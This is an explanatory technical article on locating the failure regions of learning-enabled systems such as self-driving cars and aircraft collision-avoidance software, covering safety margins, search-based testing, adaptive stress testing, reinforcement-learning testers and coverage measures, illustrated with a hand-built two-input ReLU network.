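# Finding the Failure Regions of Learning-Enabled Systems: Search-Based Testing, Statistical Sampling and Formal Verification

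## What is a failure region, and what can be asked about it?

A learning-enabled system is a machine or program with at least one part that was trained on data instead of programmed by hand. This part, usually a neural network, is called the learned component. Self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems can be learning-enabled, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables using neural networks to interpret its sonar images. Such a system may work on nearly every input and still fail on some. The failing inputs may form one connected patch in the space of all inputs or several patches far apart, and each patch is a failure region. Engineers study failure regions by searching for failures, by sampling inputs at random and by mathematical proof. They use the results to repair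 the system, to decide whether it is fit for release, or to build a monitor that hands control to a simpler fallback when the system comes near a failure region.

### A car that has to keep its distance

The main terms all appear in a driving example from *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023). A self-driving car has a camera and an object detector, which is a deep neural network. For each image, the detector outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the other vehicles and pedestrians. The rest of the car's software uses the boxes to compute steering and speed. The detector is the learned component, and the whole car, including the detector, is the system.

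A component can make an error without causing the system to fail. If the detector labels an animal on the road as a pedestrian, the car stops, and the wrong label causes no harm. Individually reliable parts can also interact in a way that causes an accident. Sharifi and colleagues therefore judge the safety of the whole car in its surroundings rather than the detector's accuracy.

A scenario is one setting of those surroundings: the time of day, the weather, the map of the town, the car's start and destination, its target speed, the number of pedestrians and the positions of other vehicles. Each scenario is a point in an input space with one dimension per parameter. The number of dimensions depends partly on the simulator, the program that stands in for the real road. In CARLA, the open-source driving simulator of this example, a tester can set ten weather parameters separately or choose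 a single preset such as a rainy sunset. Engineers usually limit the space to an operational design domain, the conditions for which they built the car, for instance motorway driving without pedestrians. (Sharifi and colleagues also count the detector's possible outputs as part of the input, because they want results that survive a retraining of the detector. For a detector that stays as it is, the scenario is enough.)

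A simulated run is a loop in which, at each time step, the car takes an image, the detector computes boxes, the car's software issues a driving command, and the simulator updates the world. The run produces a sequence of states, which a tester can compare with a requirement. In the example, the car must keep at least 1.5 metres from any vehicle in front. The oracle is the rule that labels a finished run "pass" or "fail".

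Pass or fail is a coarse record, so testers often also compute a safety margin, a number that measures how far the run was from failing. Here it could be the smallest gap to the vehicle in front during the run, minus 1.5 metres. A smallest gap of 4 metres gives a margin of 2.5 metres, and a smallest gap of 1.2 metres gives a margin of −0.3 metres, which is a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version, called robustness, for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. Negative robustness again means a violation.

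The robustness margin for a requirement can be defined in more than one way. One requirement in the survey is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the margin. Rescaling the variables changes the margin's size by different amounts in different runs, but not its sign. Two testers with different margins can therefore agree on exactly which runs fail, while their search programs, which try to reduce the margin, behave quite differently.

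The operational distribution is the probability distribution of the scenarios the car will meet in use. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can model it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. It affects how much a failure matters in practice, but not whether a given scenario ends in failure.

A failure region is a connected part of the set of all scenarios that would have a negative margin if run. The boundary is the border between this set and the remaining scenarios.

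Simulators can behave randomly. CARLA, for example, moves its pedestrians at random, so the same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next. Sharifi and colleagues therefore define unsafe regions probabilistically. A region is 5%-unsafe, for example, if more than 5% of the inputs in it lead to a violation. Where the simulator allows it, a tester can also fix the random seed and treat it as another input. This makes each run repeatable but adds a dimension in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

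### Where the term comes from

The term "failure regions" predates learned components and comes from research on fault-tolerant software at the University of Virginia. That research was published as a journal article, *Data diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1988). An earlier version of the text, which already uses the term, is an appendix to *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA.

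Ammann and Knight wanted to know whether a program that fails on one input would succeed on a slightly altered one. If a radar reading is only accurate to some tolerance, a reading shifted by less than that is equally valid, and the program can try again with it. The second attempt succeeds if the shift moves the input out of the region where the program fails, so they needed to know the geometry of such regions. They studied 27 programs that students had written from a single specification, each already run on a million random test cases. For some of the known faults, they held all but two inputs fixed, varied those two over a fine grid, and marked the grid points where the output was wrong.

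The resulting cross sections were solid, meaning that no point inside a region gave a correct result at the resolution of the grid. One cross section, from a 30-dimensional space, had about forty billion times the area of another, from an 18-dimensional space. Drawing the larger one took a grid spacing of 0.2, and drawing the smaller one took a spacing of one millionth. Random testing would almost certainly find a region of the first size but would have almost no chance of finding one of the second.

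Later studies of ordinary software have mostly found that failures cluster. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) collects several of these studies and describes the shapes of the clusters using terms from Chan and colleagues. A block is a compact patch. For example, a program that returns x instead of 2x only when both inputs lie between 0 and 10 fails on that whole square. A strip is long and thin, and typically comes from a misplaced condition, such as "y at most 0" where the programmer should have written "y at most 1". A point pattern consists of scattered single inputs, and can come from a wrong sign in a branch that runs only if both inputs are multiples of four. Chan and colleagues thought blocks and strips were more common than point patterns. Adaptive random testing exploits clustering by placing each new test far from earlier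 tests that passed. In one experiment on 12 programs with planted errors, it needed as few as half as many tests as plain random testing to find a first failure.

It is unclear how far this carries over to neural networks. The evidence on clustering comes from hand-written programs, whose faults sit in particular lines and conditions, whereas a trained network has no such lines. Sharifi and colleagues point out that two nearly identical inputs can produce quite different outputs from a deep network, and they do not assume that any region is uniformly safe or unsafe.

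Usage of the term also varies. In *VPP-ART* (2021), a paper on a faster form of adaptive random testing, the failure region is the set of all failing inputs, however scattered, so a program has exactly one. *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (2020) uses the term only for a group of failing inputs that cluster together. The narrower sense is the one that matters for testing, because a tester who has found one cluster may know nothing about the next. "Failure region" has that sense from here on.

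### Five questions

Corso and colleagues write x for everything the environment does during a run, f(x) for the resulting sequence of states, and ψ for the safety property. A run violates the property when f(x) ∉ ψ. In the driving example, x is the scenario, and the violation is a gap below 1.5 metres.

Is there a failure at all? The task of finding one is falsification:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

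A solution is called a counterexample. Any one is enough, because the requirement is a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens. Corso and colleagues contrast this with liveness properties, which state that a good event will eventually happen. No finished run can show that "the car will reach its destination some day" is false, since the car might still arrive later.

A counterexample may be a freak event that no car will ever meet, so a tester may prefer to ask which failure is likeliest. With p(x) for the probability density of x under the operational distribution, the task becomes

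maximise p(x) over all x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

The answer is again a single input, but it is harder for an engineer to dismiss as far-fetched. The answer depends on p, so a poor model of the traffic will give a poor answer.

How probable is failure? Here the result is a number:

P_fail = E[ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} ]

1{…} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes, and E is the average over inputs drawn from the operational distribution p. P_fail is therefore the total probability that p assigns to failing inputs. Corso and colleagues connect this quantity with certification, where an authority must decide whether a system is safe enough, not whether it is perfect.

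Their survey stops at these three tasks. An engineer who has to repair the car, or build a monitor for it, also wants to know where the failures lie. In the same notation the object of interest is the whole set

F = { x : f(x) ∉ ψ }

and its division into connected regions. Falsification is a weak tool for this. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) faults falsification methods for their tendency to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme or the most likely one, when a system may have several unrelated ways to fail. An answer can take the form of a well-spread collection of failing inputs, of points along the boundary, or of an explicit description of F.

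The remaining question is whether failure is impossible, that is, whether F is empty. Corso and colleagues assign this question to formal verification and leave it out of their survey. A single counterexample proves that failure is possible, but no number of passed tests proves that it is impossible. A Stanford AI Lab blog post accompanying the survey lists as an unsolved problem how confident we can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

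The five questions are not equally demanding. Anyone who knew both F and p exactly could calculate the answers to the other four, but those answers determine very little about F. A failure probability of 8% is compatible with one large region or a thousand small ones, and a counterexample identifies one point of F but not how far the region around it extends.

### Three approaches, and other ways to divide them

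Search-based testing runs the system on one input after another and uses the margins of earlier runs to choose the next inputs. Evolutionary search, for example, recombines and alters the most promising scenarios so far. Statistical sampling draws inputs at random from a known distribution and estimates the failure probability from the results. Formal verification analyzes a mathematical model of the system for a whole set of inputs at once, to try to prove that none of them makes the system fail.

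Other authors group the methods differently. Sharifi and colleagues also separate search-based, sampling-based and formal methods, but they distinguish the first two by whether a fitness function, a score of how close an input comes to the target, guides the choice of inputs. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook due in November, has only two large groups. According to Penguin Random House's description, it treats falsification and failure probability estimation together as sampling-based failure analysis and then turns to formal methods. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* follows this grouping and lists "optimization-based falsification" among its topics, so it counts even a tightly guided search as sampling. Corso and colleagues divide methods by the information they use. White-box methods use the internals of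 the system, while black-box methods only feed it inputs and observe what comes out.

These schemes do not contradict one another. Search and random sampling can reasonably be grouped together because both learn about the system from individual runs. They can also be separated on statistical grounds, because a search steers towards failures. The share of failures among its runs therefore depends on how well it steers and does not directly measure P_fail. A good search could find failures in nine out of ten runs even if the failure probability were one in a million. Importance sampling falls between the two groups because it also favours inputs that are likely to fail, but weights each result to correct for that preference.

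### A network with known failure regions

For a real car nobody knows F, which makes it hard to judge what a method has missed. A toy case small enough to solve by hand avoids the difficulty. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that the input space is a square of area 1. Let s = x1 + x2, and let the safety margin be

m = 0.6 − ReLU(s − 1) − 12 ReLU(0.1 − s)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard building block of neural networks. It returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(0.3) = 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) = 0. The formula is therefore a neural network with two hidden units, one for each ReLU term, with weights set by hand rather than by training. It also greatly simplifies the driving example by combining the car, the simulator and the margin calculation into one function from scenario to margin. For example, x1 could be the car's speed and x2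 the fog density, both scaled to run from 0 to 1.

Because each ReLU term is zero over part of the square, the margin has a simple form on each of three bands.

If s lies between 0.1 and 1, both terms are zero and the margin m is constant at 0.6. The system passes everywhere on this band, which covers just under half of the square.

If s > 1, only the first term is active, and m = 0.6 − (s − 1) = 1.6 − s, which is negative exactly when s > 1.6. The line x1 + x2 = 1.6 meets the right edge of the square at x2 = 0.6 and the top edge at x1 = 0.6, so it cuts off a triangle at the corner (1, 1) with two sides of length 0.4. Its area is ½ × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08.

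If s is below 0.1, only the second term is active, and m = 0.6 − 12(0.1 − s) = 12s − 0.6. This is negative exactly when s is less than 0.05. The failing inputs form a triangle at the corner (0, 0) with two sides of length 0.05 and an area of ½ × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125.

The network thus has two failure regions, both blocks in the older vocabulary, and one has 64 times the area of the other. In the driving interpretation, the large triangle represents fast driving in thick fog, which any tester would try, and the small one represents a car barely moving in clear air. The small triangle contains the worst failure, with a margin of −0.6 at (0, 0), compared with −0.4 at (1, 1) in the large one.

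If every point of the square is equally likely, the five questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer for the example network |
|---|---|
| Is there a failure? | Yes. At x1 = x2 = 0.9, s is 1.8 and the margin is −0.2. |
| Which failure is likeliest? | No single one, since all inputs have the same density. |
| How probable is failure? | 0.08 + 0.00125 = 0.08125 |
| Where does the failure region lie? | In two places: where x1 + x2 is above 1.6, and where it is below 0.05. |
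| Is failure impossible? | Not on the whole square. It is impossible if both inputs stay between 0.1 and 0.7, where the margin is never below 0.2. |

Two of the answers, the probability of failure and the most likely failure, change with the operational distribution. Suppose that the car spends most of its time at low speed in clear air, with density p(x1, x2) = 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2). The regions stay the same, but the large triangle now has a probability of about 0.0043 and the small one about 0.0048. The total probability of failure falls roughly ninefold, to about 0.0091, and the small triangle accounts for more than half of it. The most likely failure is now (0, 0), where the car is at a standstill on a clear day.

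## How does search-based testing find failures?

Anyone who has the formula of the example network can work out its failure regions by hand. For a real car or aircraft, a tester usually has only a simulator, which takes one scenario at a time and returns one margin, often after minutes of computing. If failures are rare, trying scenarios at random wastes most of that time. Search-based testing lets earlier margins guide the next run, which turns testing into an optimisation problem:

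minimise m(x) over all scenarios x

The search succeeds as soon as it finds an x for which m(x) is below zero, so it does not need to find the true minimum. Testers call the quantity that guides the search its fitness, a term from evolutionary algorithms, or its cost. Corso and colleagues require the cost to be below a fixed threshold exactly when a run violates the requirement. Many functions meet this condition, but some cannot guide the search. For example, a cost of 1 for every passing run and 0 for every failing run meets it but gives no information about where to search next.

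### From a requirement to a margin

A requirement in temporal logic can be translated mechanically into a margin. The previous section gave the rule against near mid-air collisions. With d_h and d_v for the horizontal and vertical distance between the two aircraft in feet, it reads:

always not (d_h < 500 and d_v < 100)

The part after "always" holds if at least one distance is large enough, that is, if d_h ≥ 500 or d_v ≥ 100. The translation turns each comparison into a difference, here d_h − 500 and d_v − 100. "Or" becomes the larger of the two numbers, because one true condition is enough. ("And" would become the smaller.) "Always" becomes the minimum over time, because a single bad moment breaks the rule. The margin of a whole encounter is therefore

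ρ = min over t of max( d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100 )

Suppose that encounter A has one critical moment, when the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically. Its margin is max(300, −40) = 300. In encounter B the distances are 400 and 170 feet, so the margin is max(−100, 70) = 70. A search would build on B, which seems much closer to failure. If the tester instead divides each difference by its limit, both encounters still pass, but A scores 300/500 = 0.6 and B scores 70/100 = 0.7, so the search would build on A.

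The maximum also creates flat directions. In encounter A, a small change in altitude leaves the margin at 300, because the horizontal term alone determines it. Corso and colleagues list some remedies, including smooth approximations of the margin. Another is to keep a separate margin for each variable and choose which one to reduce next with a bandit algorithm, which learns from past results which option to try.

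A simpler guide is the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, which *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used for the same rule. This distance can rank encounters wrongly. An aircraft that passes 110 feet directly above another complies with the rule, while two aircraft that are 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically violate it, even though they are 498 feet apart. The distance still works as a rough guide because bringing the aircraft ever closer must eventually break the rule.

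### An evolutionary search, step by step

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system that the University of Tartu runs on an experimental Lexus. In one scenario, the car drives down a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The search can vary the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off.

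1. The program draws a first population of 20 scenarios and spreads them evenly over the range of each parameter.
2. It runs every scenario in the simulator and records the fitness and the oracle's verdict.
3. It selects parents by tournament, which means that it compares a few scenarios and favours the fitter ones.
4. Crossover mixes the parameters of two parents. A child may get a car speed close to one parent's and a pedestrian distance close to the other's.
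5. Mutation shifts some of the child's parameters at random, so that the search can reach values that neither parent had.
6. The program runs the children, and the fitter scenarios survive into the next population. It then returns to step 3, until three hours have passed.

An archive keeps every scenario that the program has run, and at the end the program returns all those that failed.

The method relies on similar scenarios having similar margins, because otherwise a child scenario inherits nothing useful from its parents. A second case in the same study, a lane change on a motorway, has a random seed among its parameters. Neighbouring seeds are unrelated, so the search can do little better than guess when choosing a seed.

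### Several objectives at once

In the pedestrian scenario, a tester wants to find runs in which the car comes close to the pedestrian while moving fast. Sorokin and colleagues use a separate fitness function for each, because a weighted sum would require knowing how much distance should count against speed, and nobody knows that. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on both measures and more dangerous on at least one. Suppose the car passes the pedestrian at 0.5 metres and 2 metres per second in scenario A, at 0.8 metres and 10 metres per second in B, and at 0.9 metres and 8 metres per second in C. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. The scenarios that no other scenario dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto front.

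NSGA-II, the algorithm used in this study and many others, sorts the population into layers. The first layer is the Pareto front, the second is the Pareto front of the remaining scenarios, and so on. Within a layer, it ranks scenarios with few close neighbours higher, which keeps the population from converging on a single trade-off between objectives.

With many requirements, this ordering ranks few scenarios above others, because almost every scenario is best on some requirement. The tester also wants one violation of each requirement, not a trade-off between them. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) describes two algorithms for this purpose, MOSA and FITEST. Both treat each requirement as a separate objective, store the best test for every requirement already violated, and concentrate on the rest. FITEST also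 shrinks its population as fewer objectives remain. Giving each requirement an equal share of the time would waste any share spent on a requirement that the system cannot violate.

### Saving simulations

A run in the driving experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues took five minutes on average. Drone tests are similarly slow. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) puts the time for one simulated flight at several minutes. The paper describes an entry to an annual competition in which, since 2024, entrants have had to place box-shaped obstacles in a 70 by 40 metre rectangle so that a drone running the obstacle-avoidance software PX4-Avoidance flies dangerously close to them. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), the organisers score both how close the drone comes to an obstacle and how diverse the tests are.

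A surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts a scenario's margin from earlier runs, can save time. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes SAMOTA, an earlier tool by Ul Haq and colleagues that uses surrogates at two scales. SAMOTA trains a global model on all the runs so far and uses it to propose the best candidate for each objective not yet met. It then groups the candidates into clusters and trains a local model for each cluster, to refine the search in several promising areas.

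A surrogate's predictions can be wrong, so the program needs a rule for when to trust them. Sorokin and colleagues tested a surrogate method for comparison and put an interval around each prediction, with a width based on the surrogate's average error. If the whole interval lies on one side of the pass/fail threshold, the program accepts the prediction. Otherwise it runs the simulator. With an average error of 0.5 metres, it would accept a predicted margin of 2 metres but check one of 0.3 metres.

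Another way is to use a simpler simulator. The drone entry estimates flight paths with a program that contains the same path planner as the full simulation and runs about ten times faster. Sorokin and colleagues combined a simple and a detailed driving simulator. The simple one uses simplified physics and gives the car the true positions of obstacles, so the car has no laser scans to interpret. They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of cases for Autoware Mini and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich, and most of the matches were passes. They then trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the verdicts would match. During the search, scenarios for which the classifier confidently predicts a match run in the simple simulator, and all others run in the detailed one.

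The table gives the average number of failures per search over six searches with equal time budgets. It counts only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed.

| Scenario | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | Both simulators with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian (Autoware Mini) | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
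| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

In the pedestrian scenario, the simple simulator on its own completed the most runs, 663 per search against 360 for the detailed one, but found the fewest real failures. More runs don't help if the fitness function misdirects the search. The surrogate had a similar problem when a car cut in. It evaluated far more scenarios than the detailed simulator but found fewer failures.

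The combined method requires running paired scenarios in advance, which took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Spread over six searches, this raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still below the surrogate's 99. The classifier also misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the motorway scenario. The counts in the table are not counts of separate faults, because a search that builds new scenarios from failing ones will produce many near-copies. The next section discusses how much of the failure region such a search covers.

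### Adaptive stress testing

An evolutionary search fixes a scenario before the run and gets one score at the end. In an aircraft encounter, the effect of a pilot's command at second 20 depends on what happened in the first 19 seconds, and the number of possible command sequences grows exponentially with the length of the encounter. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. A program called the agent observes the situation at each time step, chooses an action, and receives a reward. Over many runs, it learns which actions lead to a high total reward.

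In adaptive stress testing the agent plays the environment. Its actions are disturbances, such as turns and climbs by the pilots, and Lee and colleagues reward it as follows:

- a fixed bonus R_E if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance,
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in situation s.

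Because the step rewards are logarithms, they add up to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances. Every failure earns the same bonus, so the more likely of two failures gets the higher total, and the search looks for the most likely failure. The gap between R_E and −d has to be large, because otherwise a very likely flight without a failure could outscore an unlikely one with a failure. Corso and colleagues give a version for searches that do not proceed step by step, in which the cost is the margin to failure if a run does not fail and minus its likelihood if it does.

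Without the likelihood term, the agent could nearly always find an easy but uninteresting failure by making another aircraft or car swerve into the tested one at the last moment.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing the system. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table that its designers computed in advance, rather than using a neural network. But the search treats the software as a black box, so it would work the same way on a learned component.

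The testers had only a compiled program that hid its internal state. Their agent therefore chose random seeds instead of disturbances. The simulator turned each seed into a pilot command drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic, which its makers had built from radar data. The same seeds always reproduce the same flight, so the agent can return to any earlier moment by replaying them. It explores with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. At each branching point it follows the seed with the largest value of

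Q + c √( log N / n )

Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to the branching point, and n is the number of times the agent has tried the seed there. The second term is large for seeds with few trials, which keeps the agent from settling on one seed too early. The agent occasionally adds a new seed. When it reaches a new branching point, it completes the flight with random seeds. It doesn't matter that neighbouring seeds are unrelated, because the agent only compares seeds it has tried.

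The main experiment covered 100 starting situations with two aircraft, drawn from a distribution in which near collisions are likely. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. With 2,000 simulated flights per situation, the search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Some of these failures came from the way the systems coordinate in pairs. In these cases, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three got the same instruction. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

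Given the same computing time, plain random simulation found no near collisions. The 18% depends on the choice of starting situations and on how well the search works, so it is not a failure probability. In the other 82 situations, nobody can tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it. Tree search approaches the best sequence only as the number of flights grows without limit, so after 2,000 flights it returns the most likely failure it has found, which may not be the most likely one possible.

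Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS side by side, rewarding the agent for flights in which one failed and the other did not. Across 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 flights in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X also did better in large random simulations, where its probability of near collision was 17% to 54% lower.

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, later applied the method to the version of ACAS X for small drones. A failure meant two aircraft coming within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. The trained agent produced a failure in 97% of its runs, but like the 18%, that figure is not a failure probability.

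### Does reinforcement learning beat random testing?

Ul Haq and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with many-objective search in a tool called MORLOT. They used the CARLA simulator to test TransFuser, a neural network that drives from camera images and laser scans. TransFuser had to meet six requirements: stay in lane, avoid the vehicle in front, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, arrive in time and obey traffic lights. At each step, MORLOT's agent could make one small change, for instance to the throttle of the vehicle in front, the speed of a pedestrian or the fog. For each requirement, MORLOT keeps a table of the expected future reward of every action in every situation. It chooses actions using the table for whichever unviolated requirement is closest to being violated.

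Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with MOSA, FITEST and random search on three roads, with ten runs of four hours each. MORLOT made TransFuser collide with the vehicle in front in all ten runs on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. No other method caused such a collision. MOSA and FITEST did no better than random search. The researchers attribute this to the length of the tests, since these methods had to fix a sequence of up to 2,500 steps in advance and received a score only at the end.

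MORLOT's advantage over random search disappeared in a replication when random search also used the simulator's collision sensors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) found an option in the published code that controls how the program detects collisions. By default, random search counted a collision only when the computed distance between two objects reached zero, so it missed many collisions in which the distance stopped just above zero. MORLOT's code also used the sensors. The replication ran each method 20 times per road, for 720 hours in total. On the straight road, MORLOT found 6.15 violations per run and random search without the sensors found 1.70, in line with the original result. With the sensors, random search found 6.20. The other two roads showed the same pattern, with no significant difference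 between MORLOT and random search with sensors.

Giamattei and colleagues found two reasons for this result. The tables grew by almost one row per step, so the agent rarely met the same situation twice and could hardly learn from experience. The rewards also misdirected the search. Once MORLOT had violated the easy requirements, it spent the remaining time on collisions with fixed objects, because it earned high rewards for getting the vehicle close to them. These collisions almost never happened.

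They then tried a different agent, which used a neural network instead of the table and had a single goal, to make the tested car collide with the vehicle in front. It found about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but fewer on the left turn. The reward at each step was the inverse of the distance between the vehicles, and on the left turn the agent learned to keep the other vehicle close to the tested car without a crash. With random actions, the other vehicle mostly drove straight into an obstacle at the bend, and the tested car then hit that vehicle.

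Reinforcement learning can help, but the reward has to lead the agent to failures, not merely near them. Even a reward for crashes can produce invalid failures if the agent earns it by driving recklessly. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a bonus of 30 for a crash only if its vehicle kept a safe distance when it began the manoeuvre, and a penalty if it did not. An evolutionary search then replays the agent's successful manoeuvres from other starting positions and speeds. For two driving controllers in a simple two-dimensional simulator, adding this search produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than the agent had found alone.

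### Local search on the example network

The example network shows what happens when the fitness gives no guidance over part of the input space. The simplest kind of search measures the margin at a starting point, changes x1 and x2 slightly in turn to see which way the margin falls, and then moves each input by 0.1 in that direction, staying within the square.

The search starts at (0.7, 0.5), where the sum s is 1.2 and the margin is 0.4. Raising either input lowers the margin, so the search moves to (0.8, 0.6), where the margin is 0.2, and then to (0.9, 0.7), where it is 0. At the next point, (1, 0.8), the margin is −0.2 and the system fails. Finding this failure took ten runs, three at each of the first three points and one at the last. If the search continues, it ends at (1, 1) with a margin of −0.4.

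The search reaches the same corner from every starting point with s above 1, which is half of the square. Where s is between 0.1 and 1, which is 49.5% of the square, the margin is 0.6 everywhere, so the nudges don't change it and the search stops where it began. The margin falls towards (0, 0) only where s is below 0.1, in a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. The search therefore reaches the worst failure, with a margin of −0.6, from 0.5% of the starting points.

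The usual remedy is to restart the search from many random points. With 50 starts, the chance that at least one falls in that 0.5% is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. In the other 78% of cases, the tester finds plenty of failures, all in the large triangle, and would probably report −0.4 as the worst case. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 600 starts. Searching still improves the odds, since 50 random points without it would have only a 6% chance of hitting the small triangle itself, although they would also take fewer runs.

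Searches in driving tests can also keep finding the same kind of failure. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports that AV-Fuzzer, a search with a single objective, found mostly one type of collision.

A likelihood term does not remove the difficulty. With the earlier density 4(1 − x1)(1 − x2), which favours slow driving in clear air, the most likely failure is (0, 0), where the density is 4. A search that has ended up in the large triangle will settle on the most likely failure there, just inside the triangle's edge near (0.8, 0.8), where the density is 0.16. It would report this point as the most likely failure overall, although the density at (0, 0) is 25 times as high.

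## Does a search reveal where all the failures are?

On the example network, a local search usually missed the small failure region. Even when a search finds a region, it may leave most of it unexplored because it keeps returning to the worst failures. This makes it harder for an engineer to work out why the system fails. Failures from all over a region can reveal a pattern, for instance that a car fails wherever the road bends sharply, which would suggest fitting a camera with a wider view. Fifty near-copies of one failure have almost the same value for every parameter, so the engineer can't tell from them which parameters matter.

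Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that multi-objective searches such as NSGA-II cannot cover a failure region well. They also tested three such searches, and none covered the failures better than plain random testing.

### The argument from dimensions

The argument uses two spaces: the input space, which contains the scenarios, and the objective space, whose axes are the fitness values. It has four steps:

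1. The search minimises several fitness functions at once and ranks scenarios by Pareto dominance.
2. In objective space, the oracle marks a set of full dimension as failing. With two fitness functions, the failing combinations of values fill an area and not just a line.
3. The search converges to the Pareto front, which has at least one dimension fewer. With two fitness functions the front is at most a curve, and the scenarios that produce it also form a thinner set than the failure region.
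4. The search therefore leaves most of the failure region unvisited.

The example network illustrates this if the search minimises both the margin and the fog density x2, on the grounds that a failure in thin fog is more worrying. In the large triangle, raising the speed x1 lowers the margin without adding fog, so a scenario at full speed dominates every slower one in the same fog. The undominated failures all lie on the right edge of the square, between x2 = 0.6 and x2 = 1. The search therefore converges to a line of length 0.4, which covers none of the triangle's area of 0.08. If it then finds (0, 0), in the second failure region, the population would abandon the triangle altogether. That point has the lowest margin on the whole square and no fog, so it dominates every other point and the front shrinks to it alone.

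The restriction to several objectives matters little, because a search with one objective usually converges to a single point, which covers even less. Most safety requirements also define an area of failure. For example, "closer than 0.8 metres while moving faster than 1 metre per second" describes a rectangle of distances and speeds.

Convergence to a thin set of scenarios is less certain. If all the scenarios in a patch of failures share the lowest value on every fitness function, no scenario dominates any of them, so the undominated set includes the whole patch. Sorokin and colleagues assume that no input variable or fitness function is redundant, but this does not rule out patches where every fitness function is constant.

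The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Any finite set of tests, including a random one, has dimension zero, so dimension alone cannot explain why one method covers a region better than another. Coverage depends on how far the points of the region lie from the nearest test. If the region is a narrow strip, a front that runs along the strip is close to all of it.

The archive keeps every test the search ran, so those from before it converged also count towards coverage. It should contain a sparse, even spread of early tests, some tests leading towards the Pareto front and a dense cluster around the front. The argument shows only that Pareto search isn't guaranteed to cover the failures. It doesn't determine whether the archive covers a region better or worse than the same number of random tests.

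### Measuring coverage

To compare methods by experiment, Sorokin and colleagues needed to know where the failures really are. They ran each system on a regular grid of inputs and kept the grid points that failed as a reference set Z. If A is the set of failures that a method has found, the Coverage Inverted Distance is

CID(A, Z) = average, over all points z in Z, of the distance from z to the nearest point in A

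A lower value means better coverage, and zero means the method has found every reference point. The value depends on how the tester scales the variables relative to one another, for example speed relative to time.

On the example network, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has eleven failing points. Ten are in the large triangle, and the remaining one is (0, 0). Three sets of found failures then score as follows:

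| Failures found | CID |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.29 |
| (0.9, 0.9), (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1) | 0.18 |
| The same three and (0, 0) | 0.07 |

Finding the same failure again doesn't improve a method's score, so fifty copies of (1, 1) would score the same as one. In the second row, the missed point (0, 0) accounts for 0.11 of the 0.18 because the nearest failure found is 1.22 away.

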